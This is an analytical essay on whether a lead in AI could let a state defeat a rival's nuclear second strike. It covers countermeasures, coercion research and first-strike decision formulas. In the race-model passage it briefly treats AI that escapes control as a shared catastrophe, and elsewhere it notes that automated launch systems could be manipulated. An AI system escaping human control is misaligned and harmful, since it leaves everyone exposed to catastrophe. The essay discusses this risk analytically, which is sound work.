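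Russia has also developed weapons to get around missile defence. In March 2018 President Putin unveiled the Burevestnik, a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor, and the Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. The Burevestnik's reactor is meant to give it almost unlimited range, so it could fly low, avoid known radars and approach from an unexpected direction. In October 2025 Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, said it had flown 14,000 km in a test of about 15 hours. That works out to roughly the speed of an airliner, so fighter aircraft could catch it if they could find it.

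Winter-Levy gave the Poseidon as an example of how a state could retaliate even if its enemy had a perfect missile defence. It is supposed to travel thousands of miles on its own and could attack a port from underwater. He added that a state might also smuggle small nuclear devices into enemy territory in advance, much as Ukraine smuggled the drones it used against Russian airfields. Interceptors designed to hit missiles in space could not stop the Poseidon or a smuggled device.

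In the formula R = N × s × c × p, the Burevestnik missile and the Poseidon torpedo raise p, the share of launched warheads that gets through. They do little to raise s, the share that survives a first strike, because an attacker could destroy the missiles at their bases and sink the few submarines that carry the torpedoes. They would therefore help Russia more against Golden Dome than against a disarming strike. Russia was still testing both weapons in October 2025, more than seven years after Putin unveiled them, so if the side behind in AI waited for an AI-built defence before designing a new weapon, it might be too late.

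Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that the odds favour the defender, because the attacker has to defeat every part of the force at once, while the defender only has to leave the attacker unsure of success. Many ways of creating that doubt don't require the most advanced technology, and any nuclear-armed government is likely to treat the survival of its deterrent as a top priority. They do not think the defender is guaranteed to adapt, since the Soviet Union was slow to respond when the United States learned to track its submarines. They also warn that some countermeasures are dangerous. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and a government that delegates launch authority has less control over its weapons.

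They are much less confident about a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. Lalwani said this "could really change the calculus on the nuclear deterrence question", and governments should take it seriously even if they think it unlikely. Winter-Levy expects some limits to remain even then, because armed forces rarely adopt technology as quickly as it develops and AI is still bound by the laws of physics. Geist argues that some of the problems may be beyond the computing power of even extremely advanced AI, but Winter-Levy was not sure he would go that far.

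### How fast the AI lead could grow

Recent estimates of the American lead over China differ. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported an estimate by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence that Chinese models performed 6 per cent worse than American ones in June, compared with an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent.

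By late November, however, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. It cited export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The percentages compare performance and cannot be converted into months. Public comparisons also leave out any models that companies have not released.

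An AI lead depends on computing power as well as the quality of the best models, because a country with more computing power can run more copies of an equally good model. China could therefore match an American model within months and still have far fewer automated engineers working on submarines and missiles. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its adversary's computing power could make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace, and they treat the question as open.

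A small lead could also grow if AI speeds up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recently estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

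In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) takes the same METR report to show that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Suppose American companies start nine months ahead and progress at 1.7 times the old rate for a year, while Chinese companies continue at the old rate. The lead would grow to about 17 months of progress at the old rate. If American companies progressed at ten times the old rate, it would grow to nearly ten years. But Chinese companies can use AI in their research too, and Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for an American model of this kind, and perhaps the model itself.

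Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organizational change will determine how fast it transforms society. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. These results may soon be out of date, and Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat the tests with better models.

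The forecasters and the sceptics could both be right about nuclear forces. AI might automate AI research in 2027, but a navy might still need years to place sensors in the sea and learn to trust them. Planning a disarming strike is also the kind of open-ended task Kapoor and colleagues describe, because nobody can check beforehand whether the plan accounts for every missile.

### China's chances

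*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that even if the United States won the race to AGI, it probably could not defeat China's deterrent. China has fewer warheads and less developed delivery systems than Russia, but it has its own AI industry and could use AI to automate its factories, design new weapons and protect its leaders from manipulation. As long as the United States remained unsure that a first strike would succeed, China could keep improving its forces, which would prolong that uncertainty.

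The dates fit this conclusion if China stays close behind. Suppose American AI surpasses top experts at the start of 2028 and the United States immediately starts building a system to track submarines. Pimpale estimates that this would take two to four years, so the system would be finished between the start of 2030 and the start of 2032. If China were nine months behind, it would have equally capable AI by October 2028 and then 15 to 39 months to prepare. That is enough time for decoys, jammers and new patrol routes, and probably for more missiles in its existing silos, but not for a new class of submarine.

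China could also start preparing before then, because it can guess many of the weapons it might face. In his earlier essay, Pimpale argues that very advanced AI will probably produce weapons that people already consider possible before ones nobody has imagined. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, three decades before anyone built one. Chinese planners already know about radar satellites, underwater drones and orbital interceptors.

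The same essay argues that current AI methods point to a takeoff lasting months or years, not hours or weeks, so several countries' projects could take off at about the same time and none would gain a huge lead. This is reassuring for China, but less so if the takeoff lasts only a few months, because a project nine months behind would begin its takeoff after the leader's had ended.

China is probably most exposed in the next few years, while it keeps most of its warheads apart from its missiles and relies on noisy submarines. A sudden improvement in American image analysis could reveal its mobile launchers before it had time to build anything in response. But China can shorten this period of exposure without new technology by fitting more warheads to missiles and dispersing more launchers in peacetime.

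### Russia's chances

Russia has a much larger nuclear force than China and keeps far more of it ready to fire, but it has no AI industry comparable to America's or China's. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that if the United States and China automate their industries and Russia does not, Russia's economy and armed forces will become obsolete, leaving it with little influence apart from its nuclear weapons. The essay compares this with the Soviet Union, which collapsed without a military defeat, and argues that smaller nuclear powers are even more vulnerable.

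The comparison is only partly reassuring for an American planner. Russia kept thousands of nuclear warheads after the Soviet collapse, and economic decline did not make them harmless. But decline could still weaken the deterrent through neglect, as it had by the time of Lieber and Press's 2006 model. If Russia could not afford to maintain its submarines or train its missile crews, it might become vulnerable again even if American sensors did not improve.

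Russia would still have some AI. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and Russia can run the models that Chinese developers publish. It would need chips and electricity to run them in large numbers, and would probably depend on China for the chips. China would have good reason to help, because if the United States could disarm Russia, China would have to deter the United States alone.

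Many of Russia's best countermeasures do not depend on AI. Russia can disperse its launchers across a vast territory and keep its submarines in protected waters, and it has decades of experience in hiding both. Its deterrent therefore looks safer than China's over the next five years. The order could reverse over 15 or 20 years, because China can use its own AI and factories to replace whatever stops working, while Russia would rely more and more on forces built before the competition began.

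## What an AI lead can achieve if retaliation survives

Suppose the democracies gain a large lead in AI while China and Russia keep a secure second strike. The lead would give the democracies better drones, faster targeting and richer economies, but it would not protect their cities from nuclear retaliation. Whether they could achieve a given aim would depend on how much it required China or Russia to give up.

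### Ranking the aims by nuclear risk

The table applies the earlier formula, v/(v + L), to the essays' aims. The formula gives the risk of nuclear war a government will tolerate, where v is its stake in the issue and L is the loss from a nuclear war. The table sets L at 100, and the figures for v are guesses about how Beijing or Moscow might value each issue.

| Aim | What the rival must accept | Its stake | Risk it would run |
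|---|---|---|---|
| Contain expansion, for instance into a NATO member | No new territory | 2 | 2% |
| Help Ukraine hold its ground | Failure of a war it chose to start | 10 | 9% |
| Defend Taiwan with American forces | Defeat over land it claims as its own | 20 | 17% |
| Win a limited war to retake occupied land | Loss of land it already holds | 30 | 23% |
| Force an end to repression at home | A weaker grip on power | 50 | 33% |
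| Change the regime | Loss of everything | 100 | 50% |

The last column shows the highest risk of nuclear war the rival would accept before giving way, not the likelihood of war. The democracies' own stakes matter just as much. If an American president valued an end to repression in China at 2, the president would accept a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war to achieve it, while Beijing would accept a 33 per cent risk before giving way. An AI lead that left China able to retaliate would not close that gap, because America would still lose 100 in a nuclear war.

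Containing expansion carries the least risk because the rival can comply by doing nothing. More nuclear weapons would not help much in containing a rival. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* found that states with larger arsenals than their nuclear rivals do not face fewer crises started by those rivals.

The order is approximate. A skirmish over an uninhabited reef would be safer than a full defence of Taiwan, although both would be limited wars. The risk also depends on the method. Refusing to sell China surveillance equipment carries almost no nuclear risk, but threatening to bomb the data centres that run its surveillance would carry a great deal.

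In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls for an international taboo against the worst abuses of powerful AI, and would treat some large-scale surveillance and propaganda as crimes against humanity. This would be a fairly safe way to put pressure on Beijing without a military threat, though it would probably work slowly. He goes further by raising the possibility that people can no longer accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. He does not propose overthrowing any government, but Chinese leaders who read that passage alongside his call for military superiority might conclude that the democracies' real aim was regime change.

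### Making an invasion fail

An AI lead would be most useful for deterrence by denial, for instance by convincing Beijing that an invasion of Taiwan would fail.

Suppose Beijing values taking Taiwan at 20 and expects to lose 8 in ships, troops and trade during the war. It also sees a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear war in which it would lose 100. If its chance of winning is w, the invasion has an expected value of 20w − 8 − 2, which is positive only if w is above 50 per cent. If the defenders' drones cut w from 70 to 30 per cent, the expected value falls from 4 to −4, even if the defenders can't find any of China's missile submarines.

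Amodei writes that drones have been key to defending Ukraine and would probably be key to defending Taiwan. In Ukraine, one drone watches from above and sends pictures to a command post, and a second dives onto the target. *The Arsenal of Democracy* (Freymann and Halem, 2026) reports that armies there can find and attack a target within minutes, even kilometres behind the front.

AI can speed up the search through the pictures and steer a drone after jamming cuts its radio link. Suppose Taiwan launches 3,000 drones at an invasion fleet, and it takes three hits to sink a ship. If jamming lets only 10 per cent through, 300 drones hit, enough to sink 100 ships. If onboard AI raises the share to 30 per cent, 900 hit, enough to sink 300.

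But the 3,000 drones still have to be built. Freymann and Halem argue that the United States is losing its ability to produce weapons in quantity, though not generally its technological edge. Chinese companies make far more drones than American and allied ones. By public estimates, the United States has only about 400 of its long-range anti-ship missiles. It has fewer than 50 attack submarines, and less than 60 per cent of them are operational at any time, so fewer than 30 could fight. A lead in AI models would do little to relieve these shortages until AI also sped up factories and shipyards.

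AI targeting also needs sensor data. American forces rely on a small number of fragile satellites for it, and Freymann and Halem expect China to attack them early in a war. China would have other ways to find targets because it would be fighting just off its own coast. Even so, the best public wargames suggest that the United States would probably win a large conventional war with China today, with significant losses.

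The nuclear danger would remain even if China's invasion of Taiwan were failing, because Beijing would have to accept defeat or escalate. Freymann and Halem think China's nuclear doctrine may be moving towards limited nuclear use, possibly to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. Denial is therefore safest when it persuades Beijing not to invade.

### The stability-instability paradox

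If both sides keep the ability to retaliate, smaller wars may become more likely, as Glenn Snyder argued in 1965. Suppose an attacker would gain 3 from a limited war and lose 100 in a nuclear war. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of escalation is below about 3 per cent. If both sides' nuclear forces are vulnerable, either side might fire early for fear of losing them, so the attacker may put the chance at 5 per cent and decide not to attack. Once both forces are secure, it may put the chance at 1 per cent and attack. Each war is then less likely to turn nuclear, but more frequent wars could raise the total risk. Six wars with a 1 per cent chance of escalation carry more total risk than one war with a 5 per cent chance.

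A state can also use its nuclear weapons as a shield while it seizes land with conventional forces. The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* gives Russia's intervention in Ukraine as an example of how a state might do this because its victims fear escalation. The political scientists Abraham Denmark and Caitlin Talmadge similarly worry that American threats to escalate over Taiwan become less credible as China's arsenal grows, which gives China more freedom to use conventional force nearby.

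Other scholars doubt that the paradox has much effect, because a government that can win a conventional war may not be able to stop it from going nuclear. Commanders misread the enemy, and fighting spreads. Leaders who understand this should hesitate to start a war even when both sides' nuclear forces are secure.

AI could still make small wars more tempting. A state that expected its drones to win such a war quickly, with few of its own soldiers killed, would have less reason to avoid one. This applies to a democracy with an AI lead as much as to China. If the lead also made the democracy's leaders overconfident about controlling escalation, they might start wars they would otherwise have avoided.

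### Winning a war without provoking a nuclear one

*Threading the Needle* (2025) sets out when a limited conventional victory can force a nuclear rival to give way. The state making the demand needs a military option that would succeed without going so far that the rival is likely to escalate. That risk depends on where the state fights, what it attacks, how many forces it uses and how long the operation lasts. It also needs strong second-strike forces of its own, so that the rival cannot safely answer defeat with nuclear weapons.

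India had both in 1999, after Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir and occupied mountain posts near Kargil. Each country had an estimated eight nuclear warheads. India's leaders at first used only infantry and later added aircraft, but allowed neither to cross the line. By early July the Indian army had retaken key heights. Pakistan's prime minister flew to Washington for help in ending the war, and then announced a withdrawal.

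Less than three years later, India tried to coerce Pakistan again and largely failed. After militants attacked its parliament in December 2001, India mobilized more than 500,000 troops and demanded that Pakistan hand over 20 wanted men and stop militants from crossing into Kashmir. But India had no good option for a limited attack. A retired Indian admiral complained that the country's armed forces could not provide one helicopter able to fly low over rough ground on a dark night. Taking even small areas of Pakistan would have required four to six weeks of fighting. Pakistan made some promises, kept them only partly and did not hand over the men.

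By May 2025 India could do much more from a distance. Perry World House (2026) describes Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan during a conflict that escalated quickly and lasted only days. Neither side used nuclear weapons, which shows that a state can sometimes strike a nuclear-armed rival's territory and stop before the conflict turns nuclear. But the fighting ended without settling Kashmir or the dispute over militant groups, so it is not evidence that such strikes can change the rival's policy.

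An AI lead could likewise give democracies military options they lack today. The political scientist Barry Posen argued that the United States could still have defeated Iraq in 1991 if Iraq had had nuclear weapons, but would have had to restrict its operations. Superior forces might still have driven Iraq out of Kuwait, but a march on Baghdad would have been far more dangerous. Posen's argument is a better guide to what an AI lead could achieve than Aschenbrenner's use of the same war.

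However, AI may not help an attacker limit what it hits. The nuclear and conventional versions of China's DF-26 launchers look much alike, so an AI system that quickly found and destroyed them might save an American air base on Guam but also destroy part of China's nuclear force. Chinese leaders would have to decide within minutes whether the United States was defending Guam or starting a disarming strike.

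*Threading the Needle* identifies 13 demands between nuclear powers, from 1958 to the present war in Ukraine, that one side backed at least partly by threatening a limited conventional victory. Only five worked, though two of the other eight concern Ukraine, where the outcome was still open. All five successes met both conditions, but whether an option was effective and limited enough is a matter of judgement, and it is easier to judge once the outcome is known. In 1962, for instance, Kennedy's advisers were far from sure that they could attack Cuba without setting off a wider war.

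### What the American nuclear monopoly achieved

Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, which gave it the largest military advantage any state has held over a major rival in modern times. The Soviet Union nevertheless tightened its control over Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it closed the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin.

The United States moved B-29 bombers, the type that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, to Britain, but it did not give Moscow an ultimatum to reopen the roads or face nuclear attack. The United States and Britain supplied the city by air. The Soviet Union could stop the airlift only by shooting at unarmed transport planes and risking war, and it lifted the blockade in May 1949. This was closer to denial than to nuclear coercion, because the airlift made the blockade fail.

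The American advantage was limited in practice because the United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948 and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders also held back because they did not think the public would tolerate a preemptive nuclear strike, and did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. A democracy with an overwhelming AI lead might hesitate for the same reasons.

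### Why the studies of coercion disagree

Statistical studies of later crises seem to contradict each other. Kroenig found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win a crisis. In the same journal issue, Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) called nuclear weapons "uniquely poor instruments of compellence".

*Standoffs*, a chapter of a 2017 book by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, presents their evidence in the most detail. It covers 210 threats from 1918 to 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force if it did not get one. Some threats came from several states at once, so there were 242 pairs of challenger and target. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

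Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for those without. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 per cent. After Sechser and Fuhrmann controlled for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, the difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers was no longer statistically significant. The same was true when they also counted threats that worked after limited fighting.

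Kroenig measured which side achieved its goals, not whether anyone obeyed a threat. His 52 pairs come from only 20 crises between nuclear powers. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 per cent of the crises in the database he used contain no coercive threat. The database records the 1964 hostage crisis in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat because Belgian troops rescued the hostages using American planes while Moscow only protested.

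Kroenig (2013) replied on the blog *Duck of Minerva* that Sechser and Fuhrmann's own data must be faulty. In some of their statistical models, states with weaker armies or without nuclear weapons were more successful at coercion, which he called bizarre.

A less bizarre explanation is that stronger states may ask for more. If a weak state demands a tenth of a disputed province and a strong one demands all of it, both may succeed half the time, but the strong state gains ten times as much from each success. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear powers made threats over higher stakes and found the reverse. Demands about territory or leadership made up 51 per cent of nuclear powers' threats, compared with 72 per cent of other states' threats. But this measures what each demand was about, not how much the challenger asked for.

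The size of the nuclear advantage also matters. Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin added more recent cases to the crisis database that Kroenig had used and tested every possible definition of superiority. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (2023), superiority was associated with winning when it meant having at least one more warhead than the rival, but not when it meant having at least twice as many. When one side had at least 18 times as many, the weaker side deterred it 82 per cent of the time.

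*The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* offers a better explanation for this than the idea that extra warheads make a state weaker. A vastly weaker state usually gives in before a crisis begins, unless giving in would also threaten its existence, so the crises that do occur involve weak states with a great deal to lose. An AI lead could have the same effect. China might quietly concede minor disputes to a stronger coalition, and the remaining crises would be over Taiwan or the Communist Party's rule.

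Alexander Downes and Charles Glaser make the more basic objection that neither camp's data are mainly about nuclear threats. In *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), they looked for cases since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and threatened, openly or by its actions, to use nuclear weapons. They found ten, three of which plausibly succeeded. They left out the American response to the Berlin blockade because they considered it deterrence.

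The success rate of 30 per cent means little because it rests on only ten cases. If they were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The details of the successes are more informative. In 1945 the target was Japan, which could not retaliate. In 1962 the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, but the United States promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey. In 1969 Moscow asked other governments how they would react to a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear sites, and China returned to border talks.

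The successful demands on nuclear powers were all modest. China had to hold talks, the Soviet Union had to remove missiles it had recently sent abroad, and at Kargil Pakistan had to give up posts it had occupied for a few months. None had to change how it governed its own people. This is probably the most useful finding for judging the essays, because it holds whichever database a researcher uses.

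Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, add that military capabilities matter more when a threat comes as a surprise. A state that enters a crisis knowing its rival's strength has already taken that strength into account. A democracy that revealed a new AI weapon during a crisis might therefore gain more than it would from a known lead. But as long as China could still retaliate, the democracy would have just as much to lose.

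### Restraint over Ukraine

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies sent weapons and intelligence but no combat troops. They refused to enforce a no-fly zone, which would have meant shooting down Russian aircraft. They supplied longer-range weapons only in stages, and Washington did not let Ukraine fire American ballistic missiles into Russia until November 2024.

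Fear of a wider and possibly nuclear war explains a large part of this restraint. American conventional forces were already far superior to Russia's, so military weakness does not explain it. An AI lead would have widened the American advantage without removing the fear.

Russia did not get everything it wanted from its nuclear weapons either. The West has kept helping Ukraine, and Russia has not used nuclear weapons in response to any new kind of weapon the West supplied. There is no way to know whether Western governments were too cautious or whether their caution prevented something worse.

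In June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed about a tenth of Russia's nuclear-capable long-range bombers. Russia had warned in its 2024 doctrine that it might answer such an attack with nuclear weapons, but it did not. This is the clearest evidence that a conventional attack on nuclear forces does not automatically start a nuclear war.

But the attack left Russia's land-based missiles and submarines untouched, so it did not threaten Russia's second strike. Russia had also been using its bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, so the bombers were ordinary targets in an existing war. If American drones destroyed Russian bombers during a crisis, Moscow might reasonably expect its missile launchers to be next.

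A democracy with an AI lead can use it fairly safely to help Ukraine defend itself. AI that helps Ukrainian soldiers find targets, resist jamming and repair equipment increases Russia's losses when it advances, without sending Americans into battle. Using the lead to force Russia out of Crimea would be much riskier, because Moscow treats the peninsula as its own territory.

### Venezuela and Iran

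Press reports in early 2026 described American forces using Anthropic's Claude models in the January raid that seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in strikes on Iran. These operations suggest that AI is now useful enough for real military work. It is unclear how much AI contributed, because American forces would have been far stronger than either opponent without it.

Neither Venezuela nor Iran has nuclear weapons, so the United States could attack them without risking its own cities. Washington has not tried to seize the leader of a nuclear-armed state. An attempt to capture Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would belong at the bottom of the table above, where the rival has most to lose. A series of AI-assisted victories over non-nuclear states would not show that the same methods were safe to use against China.

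Iran also shows how hard it is to compel a government even when it cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. Perry World House reports that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities, and to make Tehran negotiate away its nuclear programme, have not succeeded so far. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States lost to both North Vietnam and the Taliban despite its unquestionable technological dominance. AI might make air strikes more accurate and intelligence more complete, but a government can survive accurate strikes and still refuse to give in.

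### Would a democracy answer drones with nuclear weapons?

In footnote 34, Amodei doubts that a democracy would use nuclear weapons against a drone swarm. If he is right, a democracy could keep a perfect second-strike capability and still lose a war to an autocracy with better AI.

The Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961 are evidence against him. Soviet forces could easily have taken West Berlin, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that the Western powers leave. President Eisenhower told his advisers to make clear to Moscow that "our whole stack is in play." Kennedy wrote that the United States would have to use nuclear weapons to save the city if all else failed. Khrushchev had thought that no Western statesman was stupid enough to start such a war over a city of 2.5 million people. By August 1961 he was telling his allies that the Americans might start one, and he dropped his ultimatum.

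But Kennedy was threatening a much weaker nuclear power. *Threading the Needle* notes that the Soviet Union had only four operational launch sites for intercontinental missiles in 1961. A president who used nuclear weapons against China or Russia today would have to expect hundreds of warheads in return.

The threat of nuclear retaliation can deter an attacker even if retaliation is uncertain. Suppose an autocracy values conquering a democracy at 50 and a nuclear war at −100. Even if the swarm were sure to win, the attack would not be worthwhile if the chance of nuclear retaliation were above one in three. If the survival of the United States or France were openly at stake, few attackers could safely assume the chance was lower than that.

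A gradual attack is harder to deter. If the autocracy took the country in ten steps, each worth 5, about a 5 per cent chance of a reply would be enough to deter each one. But at each step the democracy would have to decide whether to start a nuclear war over a tenth of its territory, and its leaders might reasonably refuse at the first step and again at the second.

Drones could make such gradual attacks easier. During the Cold War, American troops in Europe served partly as a tripwire, because an attack that killed thousands of them would have been very hard for a president to ignore. If drones replaced soldiers on both sides, an attacker could take territory while killing few people, so there would be less pressure to respond.

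Nuclear weapons would also be of little direct use against a drone swarm that had already arrived. A government could not use them on drones over its own cities without destroying the cities. It could attack the factories, bases and data centres that support the swarm, but these would mostly be in the attacker's homeland, so the first nuclear strike would invite a full nuclear reply.

An AI lead, or at least parity, would therefore help most in protecting allies without nuclear weapons and in stopping attacks that proceed slowly. The democracies would need defences cheap enough to use against millions of drones. Freymann and Halem warn that the United States does not have them yet, because its air defences mainly target aircraft and missiles, and their interceptors cost too much to use against cheap drones.

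A democratic coalition might hope that the same hesitation would protect its own drones, and that Beijing or Moscow would accept a slow defeat without using nuclear weapons. Russia's restraint after it lost the bombers slightly supports this hope. But Karp may be right that autocracies are more willing than the West to use nuclear weapons, and leaders in either country would have very little to lose if a swarm threatened to overthrow their government.

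## What follows if retaliation can be defeated, or is believed to be

If an AI lead lets a state destroy or block nearly all of its rival's retaliation, or if even one government believes it does, the outcome depends on what each side believes. The table shows three situations, with invented figures for the chance that a first strike by the side ahead in AI (the leader) would disarm the side behind (the rival).

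| Situation | Leader's estimate | Rival's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The capability exists and both sides know it | 95% | 95% |
| The capability exists in secret | 95% | 5% |
| The capability does not exist, but the rival fears it | 5% | 95% |

### When a first strike starts to pay

The earlier threshold formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows how much these beliefs matter. It comes from comparing a first strike with waiting, which the paper counts as roughly zero because a state that waits survives and keeps what it has. As before, V is the prize, π the chance that the strike disarms the rival, D the cost of a nuclear war if it doesn't, and I the cost of striking whether or not it works. Striking pays only if

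πV − (1 − π)D − I > 0,

so the prize must be worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

The next table sets D at 100 and I at 1.

| Chance that the strike disarms the rival | Smallest prize that justifies it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 102 |
| 80% | 26 |
| 90% | 12 |
| 95% | 6.3 |
| 99% | 2.0 |

If a state were 95 per cent confident that it could defeat retaliation, a gain about a sixteenth as large as its losses in a nuclear war could make a first strike seem worthwhile, so a fairly ordinary dispute might be enough to prompt one.

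The formula omits several things that would make a first strike less attractive. Even a successful strike would probably harm the attacker, through a few surviving warheads, fallout or the loss of allies. If that harm is d, the smallest prize that would make a strike worthwhile rises by d. With d at 10, the figure for 95 per cent rises from 6.3 to 16.3. The formula also treats π as known, although an attacker could only estimate it, and leaves out deaths in the target country.

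Another omission has the opposite effect, making a first strike look less attractive than it would be. Schelling described a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which each side is tempted to strike because it thinks the other may be about to. If a state believes its rival will strike first with probability q and expects damage D from that strike, waiting is worth −qD. The smallest prize that would justify striking first then falls to (I + (1 − π − q)D) / π. A state with a 90 per cent chance of disarming its rival would need no prize once it put q above 11 per cent.

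In the paper's main model, of the race to AGI, waiting offers no safety. D is the cost of a catastrophe caused by AI that escapes control, and π is the chance that the AI turns out to be safe. The catastrophe would hurt everyone, whoever built the AI, so D does not affect a state's choice between leading and following. If the loser gets no share of the prize, a state will race when the prize is worth more than I/π. When π is one half, this threshold is 2, compared with 102 for a nuclear first strike, and a worse catastrophe would not raise it. A government that expected its rival to disarm it soon would move from the nuclear case towards this one, because waiting would no longer protect it.

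### A capability both sides know about

If both governments knew that a strike would probably succeed, the leading country might not need to launch one. It could make demands, and its rival would have to give in or find a way to restore its deterrent. Goldstein and Salib also worry that a country with AGI might attack its rivals before they could build their own.

The rival would probably see at least part of the capability coming and respond while it still had weapons. Building more launchers would be the safest response, since more would survive and leaders would have no less time to decide, but it would take years. A state that already had the sensors could adopt launch on warning much sooner, though that would be more dangerous.

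Goldstein and Salib describe more extreme measures. As far as the public knows, only the president can order the United States to use nuclear weapons, so assassinating the president with drones might briefly leave the country less able to respond. A government that feared this could authorise more people to launch. It could also build a "dead hand" that fired automatically unless someone sent a secret code at regular intervals. Killing the people who held the code would then cause a launch, but so would a mistake or a broken communications link. If someone had to send the code daily, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure each time, the chance of an accidental launch within ten years would be about 3.6 per cent.

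They also suggest that a weak state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile in a remote place and cause a nuclear winter, a severe cooling of the climate. Missile defence could not stop the detonation because it would not require missiles. This threat is harder to believe. In most studies, nuclear winter is caused mainly by smoke from burning cities, and an explosion in a remote area would produce much less smoke. The leader's AI might also find the stockpile.

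A rival that is about to lose its deterrent still has little to gain from firing first, because the leader would destroy it in return. The danger grows when the leader is afraid too. Suppose the rival sends its launchers out of their garrisons to protect them. The leader may think an attack is coming, or that by the next day it will have lost its chance to disarm the rival, and either belief gives it a reason to strike first. The rival knows this, so it has reason to fire at the first sign of incoming missiles.

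### A secret capability

A leader that keeps its capability secret cannot use it as a threat, but it may take more risks in a crisis. By the earlier formula, a government will tolerate up to a v/(v + L) risk of nuclear war. Suppose the leader values a dispute at 2, the rival values it at 20, and each expects to lose 100 in a nuclear war. The leader will tolerate a risk of about 2 per cent and the rival about 17 per cent, so the leader backs down first.

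If the leader secretly has a 95 per cent chance of disarming the rival, its expected loss falls to about 5 and it will tolerate a risk of 29 per cent. The rival doesn't know this and still holds out until the risk reaches 17 per cent, so the crisis becomes about eight times as dangerous before either side gives way. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar problem with cyberattacks, where a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent has already compromised its systems, and both sides may expect to win.

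Revealing the capability might make the rival back down sooner, but it would also show the rival what to fix. According to Pruet and colleagues, it is difficult to determine when releasing information about a secret capability is stabilizing. The leader also could not count on choosing when the rival found out, because the secret might leak. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold secrets to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985, and helped the Soviets learn how well the Americans could track their submarines. A leader that expected such a leak might be tempted to use the capability while it still worked.

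### A capability that exists only in the rival's fears

The rival cannot easily find out whether a secret capability exists. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. During the Cold War, each side could photograph the other's silos, but a satellite photograph of a data centre reveals very little about whether its software can find mobile launchers.

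A rival that only feared its retaliation could be defeated would take many of the same steps as one that knew it. It would build more weapons, delegate authority to use them and prepare to launch on warning. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quicker to launch, and they think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind. But an AI system short of superintelligence might miss things that people grasp intuitively, and an enemy might manipulate it.

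Officers who fear being disarmed are also more likely to believe a warning of attack. Suppose that on any day of a crisis a warning system has a 99 per cent chance of detecting a real attack and a 1 per cent chance of reporting one that isn't happening. If officers put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 10,000, an alarm raises it to about 1 per cent. If they put it at 1 in 100 because they believe the other side can disarm them, the same alarm raises it to 50 per cent.

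In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real first strike to start with more than five missiles. An officer who believed American AI could disarm Russia with a few well-chosen weapons might find that reasoning less convincing.

### When the leader is wrong about itself

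The leader may also overestimate its own capability. Its officials might believe that a strike has a 95 per cent chance of success when the true figure is 5 per cent. To them, this would look the same as a real secret capability. By the threshold formula, they would consider a strike worthwhile for a prize of 7, although the expected loss would be about 96.

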